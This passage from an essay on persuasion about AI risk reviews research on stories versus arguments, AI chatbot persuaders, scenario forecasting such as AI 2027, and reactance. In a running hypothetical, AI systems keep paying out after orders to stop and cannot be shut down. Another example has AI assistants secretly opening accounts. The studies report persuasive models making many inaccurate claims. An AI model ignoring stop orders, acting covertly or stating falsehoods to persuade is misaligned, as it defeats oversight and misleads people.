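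Stories may also attract people who would skip a lecture. The head-to-head experiments don't measure this advantage because, as Rahmani and colleagues point out, none of those in their sample let people choose whether to watch. In several of them, though, participants enjoyed the story more. Viewers of a film about detecting cervical cancer, for example, rated the dramatised version as more interesting than the instructional one. If stories do attract a larger audience, they could have a larger total effect even if they were no more persuasive per viewer. This matters much more to a broadcaster than to the friend, whose listener is already sitting opposite him.

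### Chatbots that argue and chatbots that tell stories

There is reason to expect arguments to do well with forecasts. The story about Maria describes one weekend at one firm, which is as consistent with a 2% chance of losing control of AI as with a 30% chance. An argument can give reasons why the chance is high and identify conditions that would lower it. Statistics, where they exist, can show how often something similar has happened. People need this kind of information to form an estimate, though it may not persuade them.

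The largest direct test of the idea used AI models as the persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

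The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The information instruction told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, and the storytelling one told it to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives. Others told it to appeal to the participant's moral values (moral reframing), to show that other people agreed, to argue as British politicians do in parliamentary debates, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, which campaigners call deep canvassing. The last described all these techniques and let the model choose among them.

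The information instruction worked best, moving people 10.60 points compared with the control group. The basic instruction, which just told the model to be persuasive, moved them 8.34 points. Averaged across the experiments, the information instruction had an advantage of 2.29 points over the basic one. No other instruction had an advantage of more than 1.37 points, so information beat storytelling by at least 0.9 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, although both have research behind them.

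Facts also seem to explain much of the difference between instructions. Instructions that produced more checkable claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.30 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across every combination of model, training and instruction they tried. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the difference, since an instruction to use facts may also change the conversation's tone or how confident the model sounds.

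The experiments are weaker evidence about stories than they first appear. The researchers varied the models' instructions, but a model told to use stories could still cite facts. Participants also had to keep typing replies, which interrupts a story and makes it less absorbing, and an AI model has no personal experiences to share. The friend can't produce 20 relevant facts on almost any issue within minutes, as a chatbot can, so he should expect a smaller benefit from citing many facts.

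Conversation mattered more than the choice of strategy. Hackenburg and colleagues report that a 200-word persuasive text by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved people by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the gain from conversation was 3.60 points. About 40% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later. The friend may therefore gain more by letting the listener reply than by choosing between a story and an argument.

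In a second set of experiments, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada they told some of the models to avoid facts and evidence. The share of participants who said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, rose by 7.20 percentage points when the models arguing for him could use facts, and by 2.46 points when they were told not to. But Lin and colleagues found that avoiding facts did not significantly reduce the models' effect on vote choice for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for either candidate in Poland.

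The models in these election experiments relied mostly on politeness and evidence, but the researchers had instructed them to make a respectful case with arguments, as Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive*. This weakens the experiments' support for argument. The experiments also didn't compare facts with stories, because a model that avoids facts doesn't necessarily tell a story instead.

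A story may be less persuasive when its teller has an obvious point to make, but an argument can evidently have an effect without hiding its purpose. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their preferences anyway. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025) that AI dialogues also reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

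### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the models' claims were true. They used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = .84). 81% of the claims scored above 50, the study's cutoff for accuracy.

But the most persuasive instruction, to concentrate on information, also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. Under the other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. At those rates, a participant would encounter nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation under the first instruction and about two under the others. Models in the election experiments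 also made inaccurate claims, and in all three countries, those arguing for candidates on the political right did so more often.

The false claims do not appear to have made the models more persuasive. After adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that conditions with more inaccurate claims persuaded better. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction. That was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, it gives the friend no reason to think that invented figures would help him. But if the listener cannot check his figures while he is talking, wrong ones may persuade her as much as correct ones.

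## Why does a detailed scenario make a future seem more likely?

The friend's scenario about insurers is a series of imagined events with dates attached. A listener may still raise her estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, because people tend to judge an event more likely once they have pictured how it would happen. She may be right to raise it if she had overlooked this way of losing control, but the scenario may only have made a possibility she already knew about easier to picture.

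### Imagining an election result

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on whether imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his chances were better than those who imagined Ford winning. In the other experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but imagining a good or bad season did not affect predictions of the team's record.

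Some students also had to explain the outcome they imagined, but this made no difference to their predictions. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. He compared groups who had imagined different outcomes, so the difference between them doesn't show how much imagining an outcome changed either group's predictions.

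Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, believed more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined watching and enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. The subscriptions are weaker evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, because imagining the pleasure of a service may just make people want it.

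Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different mechanism. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits what they know. This assumption affects what evidence they look for and how they weigh it, and they neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Following a scenario is probably such a task, since listeners have to accept the earlier events to make sense of the later ones.

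In later work, Tešić and Hahn describe the rise in confidence after an explanation as a consistent finding, and Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) report that merely specifying a future event makes it seem more likely. They report a stronger effect when people imagine or explain the event first. Whichever mechanism is right, the friend could counter the effect by also asking the listener to imagine in detail a 2032 in which the systems stop when told to.

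### Running the future in one's head

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people often judge likelihood by running something like a mental simulation. To judge whether the United States would send troops to secure Saudi Arabia's oilfields within ten years, someone starts from the world as she knows it and looks for a path to an intervention. She judges the intervention likely if she finds a path easily, and unlikely if every path needs a strange coincidence.

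An event can be easy to imagine without being likely. Kahneman and Tversky gave students a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck driven by a drugged teenager hits his car at a junction, and asked them to complete the sentence "If only...". When the story said he had taken an unusual route home, 33 students undid the accident by changing his route, compared with only 8 when he had taken his usual route. The students changed what was unusual in the story and left arbitrary details alone. Nobody suggested, for example, that he could have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although this would have saved him too.

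Kahneman and Tversky call a change "downhill" if it removes something surprising and "uphill" if it introduces something unlikely. A good scenario gets from the present to its ending by mostly downhill steps. The friend's scenario does this. Firms adopt a tool that saves money and then cut the staff who check it, as the listener would expect. By the time the systems ignore an order, she has already accepted the conditions that make it possible. Kahneman and Tversky add that a scenario is especially satisfying when the path to its ending isn't obvious at the start, because the intermediate steps then make the ending seem more probable.

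They also hypothesised two biases, but said that research was lacking: people favour scenarios with dramatic turning points, and they underestimate what slow, incremental change can produce. A gradual loss of oversight over twenty years might therefore seem less likely than a crisis on a particular Sunday, regardless of the actual odds.

People probably also judge an outcome with one plausible path to be more likely than one that any of many unlikely events could cause. Suppose a plan can fail in 20 independent ways, each with a 3% chance. No single failure makes a convincing story, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

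### More convincing and less probable

Probability theory limits how likely a scenario can be. The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Two events, A and B, can never be more likely to happen together than A is to happen at all, because P(B given A) is at most 1. Rating the combination as more likely is the conjunction fallacy, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1983.

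Several of their problems were forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to judge the probability of events in 1983. Half judged a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and half judged an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. An earthquake is only one possible cause of a flood and California only one possible place, but the average estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake version and 2.2% for the plain flood. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less than an ordinary average.)

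Professional experience did not prevent the error. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension at 0.47%. The estimates were 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption and 0.36% for the same drop accompanied by a dramatic rise in oil prices.

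Adding a motive, like adding a cause, can make an event seem more likely. Students read about a man under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. On average, they ranked "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely than "killed one of his employees", although the second statement covers every motive.

Some critics think such errors partly reflect how people read the questions. Someone might read "an invasion and a suspension" as "a suspension if there is an invasion", which could well have a higher probability. Tversky and Kahneman tested this explanation with a question about a health survey. Many people had given a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Their estimates for the combination averaged 45%. A new group, asked what percentage of the men over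 55 had had a heart attack, gave 59%, so the people who made the error were not simply answering the conditional question.

The friend's scenario has five steps. Suppose the listener thinks each one is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The figure is invented, and high for events this far ahead.

| Step | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
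| AI systems become reliable enough to handle insurance claims | 80% | 80% |
| Most insurers let them do so from start to finish by 2030 | 80% | 64% |
| Competition pushes insurers to drop the human checks | 80% | 51% |
| In 2032 several systems keep paying out after orders to stop | 80% | 41% |
| Operators cannot shut them down without shutting down their companies | 80% | 33% |

Each added step makes the scenario less probable but may make it more convincing. Without the third step, the listener might wonder why nobody noticed the payments. Kahneman and Tversky suggested, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. A listener who judged this scenario by its weakest link would think it about 80% likely, but the chance of all five steps happening is 33%.

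Counting cases helps people avoid the error. In the original health survey question, 65% of 147 people gave the higher figure to the combination. When the question described 100 men and asked how many fell into each group, 25% of 117 people made the error. When people also had to say how many of the 100 men were over 55, 11% of 360 made it. The friend could ask the listener to imagine 100 versions of the next ten years and say in how many the first step happens, then in how many of those the second happens, and so on. Her answers would still be guesses, because nobody can survey future worlds, but they would at least be consistent.

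### When a scenario should change a forecast

Separate groups of analysts in Istanbul answered the two questions, so each analyst may have been consistent even though the groups' answers contradicted each other. The people who judged only the suspension may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If so, the others, who were told about a possible invasion, had a good reason to think a break in relations more likely. At least one group was wrong, but the result doesn't show which.

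The 33% in the table is likewise only the chance of losing control in this particular way. The total chance of losing control also includes every other way it could happen, so it must be at least as high. A listener who finds one weak step in the scenario has a good objection to that scenario but hasn't shown that the outcome is unlikely.

Tversky and Koehler dealt with both kinds of case in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

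P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s, for support, measures how strong the evidence for each description seems. "Unpacking" a description, or listing the specific ways it could come true, usually adds to its support. Unpacking H therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking A lowers it.

Suppose the listener's support for losing control is 2 and her support for keeping it is 98, so she estimates a 2% chance of losing it. If the scenario raises the 2 to 6, her estimate becomes 6/104, or about 5.8%. If the friend then describes in equal detail how regulators might step in, or how AI might remain an office tool, the 98 might rise to 144, and her estimate would fall to 6/150, or 4%.

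Such a change is justified if the description brings in something she had left out. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and to "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other half had a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, though together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% to 16%. Some doctors may have forgotten appendicitis, in which case the longer list improved their estimates.

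Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% although exactly one of the four must happen. Forgetting can't explain this result, because physicians know that a patient might live between one and ten years. Naming an outcome drew attention to it, and the physicians gave it too much weight.

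The listener can apply this distinction to her own estimate. If she had never considered that competition might lead firms to remove their own safeguards, she should add roughly the probability of that route to her 2%, less any overlap with routes she had already counted. If she thinks it adds 3 percentage points, her estimate should become 5%, however vivid the scenario was. If her 2% already included that route, a well-told story is no reason to change it. To be fair, she should search just as hard for overlooked reasons why things might go well. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail.

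Extra detail doesn't always make an event seem more likely. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001), 162 students answered questions such as how likely it is that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old, hates some types of pets. Their estimates averaged 56.2% for the plain version and 44.6% when the question named an unlikely example first ("horses or some other types of pets"). Naming a likely example, such as tarantulas, made no reliable difference, although support theory predicts that it would. The study analysed only seven questions, but it suggests that a scenario with an unlikely route to disaster could make disaster seem less likely than no scenario at all.

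Numbers can have the same effect. In experiments by Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, people judged a risk less likely after learning the probability of each of its causes. In one experiment, everyone read that there was a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some also read that seven species spread it, with chances of around 8% each that added up to 58%. Karmarkar and Kupor explain the effect as something like averaging, in which people notice that each cause is improbable and let this lower their impression of the total, even though they have been told what it is. Listing seven routes to losing control of AI, each with a small percentage, might therefore worry a listener less than giving only the total.

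### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to change minds about AI with a detailed scenario. It follows AI development in dated steps to two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Its team includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he was concerned that it was acting recklessly, Eli Lifland, an AI researcher with a record of accurate forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander. The team offered the scenario as a possible future, though The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a "detailed fictional scenario".

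The introduction to *AI 2027* says that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so the team tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant describing one future among many. It says the scenario aims for predictive accuracy and is "not a recommendation or exhortation". The team also invited people to argue against the scenario and planned prizes for the best alternatives. This fits the advice that follows from support theory, because a reader who works through several futures in equal detail has less reason to favour one merely because she can picture it.

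Writing a scenario can also test the writer's own ideas. Few people would object to a call for the democratic, multinational development of human-level AI. But if the person making it has to write down who would sign the agreement, and what happens when one country breaks it, she may discover that she has no plan. Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo, introduced scenario forecasting as a method for both truth-seeking and advocacy. Those aims can conflict, because the writer may not have evidence for the details that make a future vivid to readers.

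A reader could mistake the date in the title *AI 2027* for the team's shared forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 partly because he still thought it the most likely single year. The most likely year can come before the median if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many later years. Other members, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, which means roughly a one in five chance that things go at least that fast. The Star, however, reported that the authors expected AI to surpass human-level intelligence within two to three years, which is close to Kokotajlo's view but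 sooner than some of his colleagues' forecasts.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has himself long warned about AI, described the general danger in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the conjunction fallacy that predates the scenario. He wrote that futurists could write detailed, plausible histories of the future, and that readers could accept many unsupported claims because a few strong-sounding ones are at the centre.

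Others objected to the scenario's assumptions. When a defender pointed out that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety, *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* replied that this shows he disagreed with the company on at least one serious matter, but not that his other assumptions differ from the company's. A scenario presents its assumptions as part of a story, without defending them, so this objection applies to scenarios more than to arguments.

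The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had commented on a draft, praised the scenario in a post also titled *AI 2027*. He was impressed by the research, supporting evidence and explanations, which he contrasted with simply naming a year. He has a point, because some details support the forecast, such as a footnote that explains why computing power should grow at a certain rate. Other details, such as an invented meeting in an invented month, only make the forecast easier to picture, and readers may not separate the two kinds. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read the scenario, the same evidence without the plot, or the scenario together with a rival one, and comparing their forecasts afterwards.

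### Writing oneself into the future

*AI 2027* tells everyone the same story about governments and companies, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' As-If Machine helps people write stories about themselves. A participant fills in a form about her life, and AI models use her answers to write an opening, work out how the event would affect her and connect the effects into a plot. She then continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever she pauses, the system suggests a few words, which she can accept or ignore.

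The first experiment had 1,007 participants and was about cuts to US science funding. Some used the system to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to training grants. Others read a prepared story about a girl whose cancer was cured, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 participants, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its prepared story came from a NATO workshop.

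Compared with the prepared stories, the personal ones increased psychological closeness about equally in both experiments, but they changed attitudes much more on satellites than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years. Political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding, compared with 0.7% for satellite security. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness was associated with a larger difference in attitudes to satellites (0.62) than to science funding (0.41).

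The results for familiarity are consistent with this. Among people who said they knew little about science funding, the personal story changed attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the prepared one. Among the rest, the effect was almost zero. In the satellite experiment, the estimates were also larger for less familiar people, but the difference was statistically reliable only in the comparison with unrelated writing. The researchers did not vary how settled people's views were, and the experiments differed in other ways. The science study measured attitudes with two questions, including one about how much the respondent had benefited from American science. The satellite study used seven, including some about opposing politicians who cut the budget.

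Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked whether the stories changed attitudes by making the issue feel close or by absorbing people in the plot (transportation). They pooled the 1,265 people who had written a personal story or read a prepared one. The indirect effect through closeness alone was 0.15. Another 0.05 came through a path in which closeness increased transportation, which then affected attitudes. Transportation alone contributed nothing. Together these paths accounted for 59% of the effect on attitudes.

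Both groups had a story and could become absorbed in it, so the comparison can show only what the personal version added. It doesn't show that transportation is unimportant in persuasion generally. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as in other mediation analyses, since people may have described the issue as close because they had come to care about satellites.

The experiments also don't show that people came to think the events more likely. The questions about closeness covered whether participants could imagine the effects and whether the issue felt relevant to their lives. Someone could answer yes to both and still put the chance of a satellite attack at 1%. Similarly, a story about AI taking over the listener's own insurance office might make the subject feel personal without changing her forecast.

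Some participants did learn something that should affect their judgement. About a third of the positive comments in the satellite study described discovering everyday dependencies or vulnerabilities, such as card payments' reliance on satellites. Scenarios are useful when they show people connections they had missed.

Details also gave people reasons to reject a story. In the science study, the 14-month wait was the second most common theme in comments on what worked and also in comments on what did not. In the satellite study, the most common complaint was implausibility, at 37% of substantive criticisms, and one participant found the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". The effect on attitudes was still larger in that study, so the stories worked on average despite the complaints.

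## Why do people resist being told what to think?

A listener may reject a scenario because a detail seems implausible. Even if she finds every detail plausible, she may push back because she feels that someone is trying to decide for her. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm called this second reaction reactance and proposed a theory of when it occurs. Most of the evidence comes from studies of messages about drinking, smoking and other health habits, so it is less certain that people react the same way when someone tells them their forecast is wrong.

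### A freedom, a threat and an attempt to win it back

Brehm's theory starts with a freedom that a person believes she has. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that this can be a freedom to act, to feel an emotion or to hold an attitude, but she must know about it and think she can exercise it. An employee who assumes that her firm chooses her software does not lose a freedom when the firm orders her to use a chatbot.

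Anything that makes it harder for a person to exercise a freedom threatens that freedom. In persuasion, the threat is usually the attempt to influence her. The threat produces reactance, the motivation to restore the freedom. Reactance should be stronger the more the freedom matters to her.

The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do what the message forbids, as when a student drinks after reading a warning against drinking. Researchers call this a boomerang effect. The student could also restore his freedom indirectly by liking alcohol more, spending time with people who drink, thinking less of whoever wrote the warning, denying that drinking is a problem, or using cannabis.

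Suppose the friend says, "No reasonable person can deny that we will lose control of AI." The listener might become more certain that AI will remain an office tool. Or she might decide that her friend has become a fanatic and leave her estimate at 2%. A study that recorded only her estimate would then miss her reaction.

In *Attitude Change from an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) presume that reactance often weakens persuasion without reversing it. They point out that a message may also contain good information or come from an expert, and that the issue may not matter much to the audience. If the friend's argument would have raised the listener's estimate from 2% to 10% and his tone kept it to 6%, reactance would have halved the argument's effect, but she would still have moved towards his view.

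### Measuring anger and objections

For decades researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects. Brehm and Sharon Brehm wrote in 1981 that nobody could measure it directly. Inferring it this way made the theory too easy to confirm, because anyone whose message failed could blame reactance.

In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four models of reactance. Reactance might consist only of counterarguing, only of anger, or of both with separate effects on persuasion. Or it might be a single reaction in which anger and negative thoughts are so mixed that researchers cannot separate their effects. They gave people forceful or mild messages about flossing and student drinking, and the single-reaction model fitted the answers best on both topics, with anger and negative thoughts contributing about equally. In 2013 Stephen Rains pooled 20 studies with 4,942 participants and also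 found that this model fitted best.

Researchers measure anger by asking people to rate, from 0 to 4, how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them. They also ask people to write down what they were thinking. Trained coders divide the answers into separate thoughts, remove feelings and anything irrelevant, and count the negative thoughts that remain. A thought such as "Is this claim true?" could be an objection or a sincere question, so some researchers let participants classify their own thoughts.

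A high score doesn't show that someone felt a threat to her freedom, because bad grammar or an ugly font can also cause anger and negative thoughts, as Reynolds-Tylus notes. Researchers therefore also ask people whether, for example, the message "tried to make a decision for me", and test whether their answers predict the anger and negative thoughts. Even these tests measure feelings and thoughts, not a drive to restore freedom. Schumpe and Leander (2025) say in *Rebels for a Reason* that the motivational part of the theory remains largely an assumption.

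People also differ in how prone they are to reactance. The trial *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* measured this with the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, which has 11 statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me". According to Reynolds-Tylus, people who are more prone to reactance see more threats to their freedom in messages and resist persuasion more. But one statement on the scale is about irritation when someone points out the obvious, which need not involve freedom.

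### Two small links

Freedom-threatening language commands readers or leaves them no choice, as in "you must" or "it is impossible to deny". *Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2025) pooled 146 effect sizes from 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. Compared with milder wording, this language increased anger (r = .21), negative thoughts (r = .17) and reactance overall (r = .20). An r of .20 (a d of about 0.41) means that a randomly chosen reader of the forceful version would show more reactance than a randomly chosen reader of the milder one about 61% of the time.

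Li and Shi also found that people who were angrier (r = −.23) or had more negative thoughts (r = −.18) were less persuaded. If we take −.20 as a round figure for reactance as a whole, we can multiply the two links, as in a mediation analysis, to estimate how much persuasion forceful wording costs through reactance:

0.20 × (−0.20) = −0.04

This is a d of about −0.08, so a random reader of the milder version would be more persuaded than a random reader of the forceful one only about 52% of the time. An experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Multiplying the links for anger and negative thoughts separately gives −0.048 and −0.031. Adding these would partly count the same reaction twice, and the total would still be only −0.08.

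As in other mediation analyses, the second link is only a correlation. People who disagreed from the start may be both angrier and harder to persuade, in which case the effect of reactance is weaker than −0.04. But imprecise questionnaires could make the links look weaker than they are. The calculation also leaves out other effects of forceful wording, which might make a recommendation clearer or make the speaker seem unreliable.

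*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, and its findings generally fit the theory. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news account of the work, describes the link between reactance and persuasion as consistent but relatively weak. The number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so adding more forceful wording to an already forceful message may do little further harm. Results varied widely between studies. The two meta-analyses are similar enough in scope that they probably share many experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

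Hong Kong Baptist University, where Li and Shi work, went much further when it announced their results, claiming in *Ditch the directives* that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what a message asks. The correlations do not show this, because they would look the same if angry readers were also persuaded, but less than calm ones. To detect a reversal, researchers need a comparison group that received no message.

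### Softer wording and a reminder of choice

The simplest remedy is to command less. In a study by Grandpre and colleagues that Reynolds-Tylus describes, adolescents who saw an indirect anti-smoking message were less inclined to smoke in future than those who saw an explicit one. But indirect messages are easier to misunderstand, and a health campaign has to make clear what people should do. Describing the benefits of following advice instead of the harms of refusing it appears not to help, since Li and Shi found almost no difference in reactance between the two (r = −.02).

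Some researchers keep the direct advice and add a closing reminder that the choice is the reader's, such as "You are free to decide for yourself". Reynolds-Tylus reviews three tests:

- Miller and colleagues found that the reminder made students feel less threatened by a message about exercise.
- Bessarabova and colleagues found that it helped after a forceful message about recycling but made no difference after a mild one.
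- Quick and colleagues found no benefit in radio advertisements for organ donation, though their reminder had fewer than ten words and the earlier ones had more than fifty.

The reminder may therefore mostly repair damage that the wording has already done.

A related technique is to end a request with "but you are free to refuse". Researchers have generally found that this makes people more likely to agree, for instance to give a stranger money for the bus. But people can agree to a request without changing their minds, so this is weak evidence that the technique changes beliefs.

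Offering a real choice has also reduced resistance. Students felt less threatened when a message about skin cancer suggested either sunscreen or protective clothing than when it recommended only one. In an experiment by Reynolds-Tylus and colleagues, people reacted less against a message that let them choose among five ways to save energy or water than against one that told them to do all five. This seems hard to apply to a forecast. People can reasonably choose an energy-saving habit because it suits their lives, but that isn't a good reason to choose a probability of losing control of AI.

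The evidence is weaker for warning people that a message may annoy them. Such a warning reduced reactance in one study, but the same researchers could not reproduce the result. In a further experiment, the warning helped only when the message used mild language.

The friend can partly avoid the conflict between being clear and leaving the listener free to decide. If he says "I would put it at about 30%, and here is why," he states his view explicitly without telling her what to think. "It might possibly happen" is also gentle, but she could take it as agreement with her estimate of 2%.

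### Other reasons to say no

If a message annoys people and makes them object, researchers will count that as reactance, whatever the objection was. But a listener may resist because the evidence is poor. If a friend tells her that AI assistants everywhere are secretly opening accounts for themselves, she is right to ask how he knows, yet a researcher coding her response could count the question as a negative thought. If he persuaded her by using a softer tone that stopped her from asking, she would be less well informed.

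She may also resist because of who she is or whom she would have to agree with. In *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025), which reports two experiments with 240 and 259 people, political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals did by each of the pro-environmental messages. Perhaps they valued their freedom more, or perhaps they disliked environmental messages and showed it in their answers to the questions about freedom.

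People may also resist to avoid losing face. If the listener has told her colleagues that warnings about AI are science fiction, changing her mind in front of them could be embarrassing. Schumpe and Leander suggest that when an attitude helps someone win social approval, persuaders should offer another way to win it. They cite an experiment about excitement rather than approval, in which thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence after learning of a peaceful but exciting way to pursue their cause. By the same reasoning, the friend could speak to the listener alone, or give her new evidence so that she can change her mind without implying that she was foolish before.

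Distrust can also look like reactance. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) reviews the dispute over messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. It notes that van der Linden and colleagues found no reactance to such messages, although conservatives considered them more manipulative than liberals did. A reader who suspects manipulation may disbelieve the source while still feeling free to disagree.

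Researchers could tell these causes apart by changing one thing about a message at a time and seeing whether resistance falls. The table gives predictions, not results.

| Why the listener resists | What should reduce her resistance |
|---|---|
| She feels that her friend is deciding for her | The same argument in words that leave the judgement to her |
| The evidence is weak | Better evidence, even in blunt words |
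| Agreeing would set her against people like her | The same argument from someone in her own group |
| She would lose face | The same conversation in private |
| She distrusts the source | The same argument from someone she trusts |

### Threats to freedom of opinion

Not all researchers define reactance to include opinions. Rosenberg and Siegel (2018), in *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory*, describe it as a response to threats to freedom of behaviour. Ratcliff's 2021 definition, quoted in Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance*, covers freedom of "thought or action". The broader definition fits Brehm's own view, but using it requires evidence that threats to freedom of thought have the same effect as threats to freedom of action.

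Sensenig and Brehm tested this with 90 students at Duke University. Each student expected to write essays on five issues and believed that another student in a separate room would choose which side they both took. The first issue was whether the government should stop giving federal aid to church-run schools. The experimenter then sent each student a note in which the other student supposedly chose the side the recipient already favoured.

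In the control group, the other student's note was worded as a request ("I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you"). In the other two groups, it was worded as a decision ("I've decided we will both agree with this"). One of these two groups expected her to decide only the first essay, and the other expected her to decide all five. The students then gave their opinions again on a 31-point scale.

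People whom the note had asked to agree moved 1.37 points further towards their own side. Those who expected one decision moved 0.27 points away from their own side, which was not reliably different from the control group. After someone ordered them to defend their own opinion, those who expected five decisions moved 4.17 points away from it, and differed from the control group by about one standard deviation of the change scores.

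Both groups that received an order read the same words, so the wording alone cannot explain the difference between them. Students in all three groups rated the supposed note-writer about equally likeable and competent, so dislike of her is a less likely explanation. A friend who disagrees about AI once might therefore provoke less reactance than one who seems likely to keep bringing it up.

Sensenig and Brehm's result comes from only one small experiment. Eyres (1974) used the same method in two more for a master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland. His principal analysis did not confirm that people move away from a threatening message, or that they move further when it threatens more freedoms. In experiments on censorship from the same period, people moved towards a position after learning that a censor would not let them hear it argued, but dislike of the censor could also explain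 that result. Sensenig and Brehm's note also restricted what students could write, and it did not give reasons or tell any student that her opinion was mistaken.

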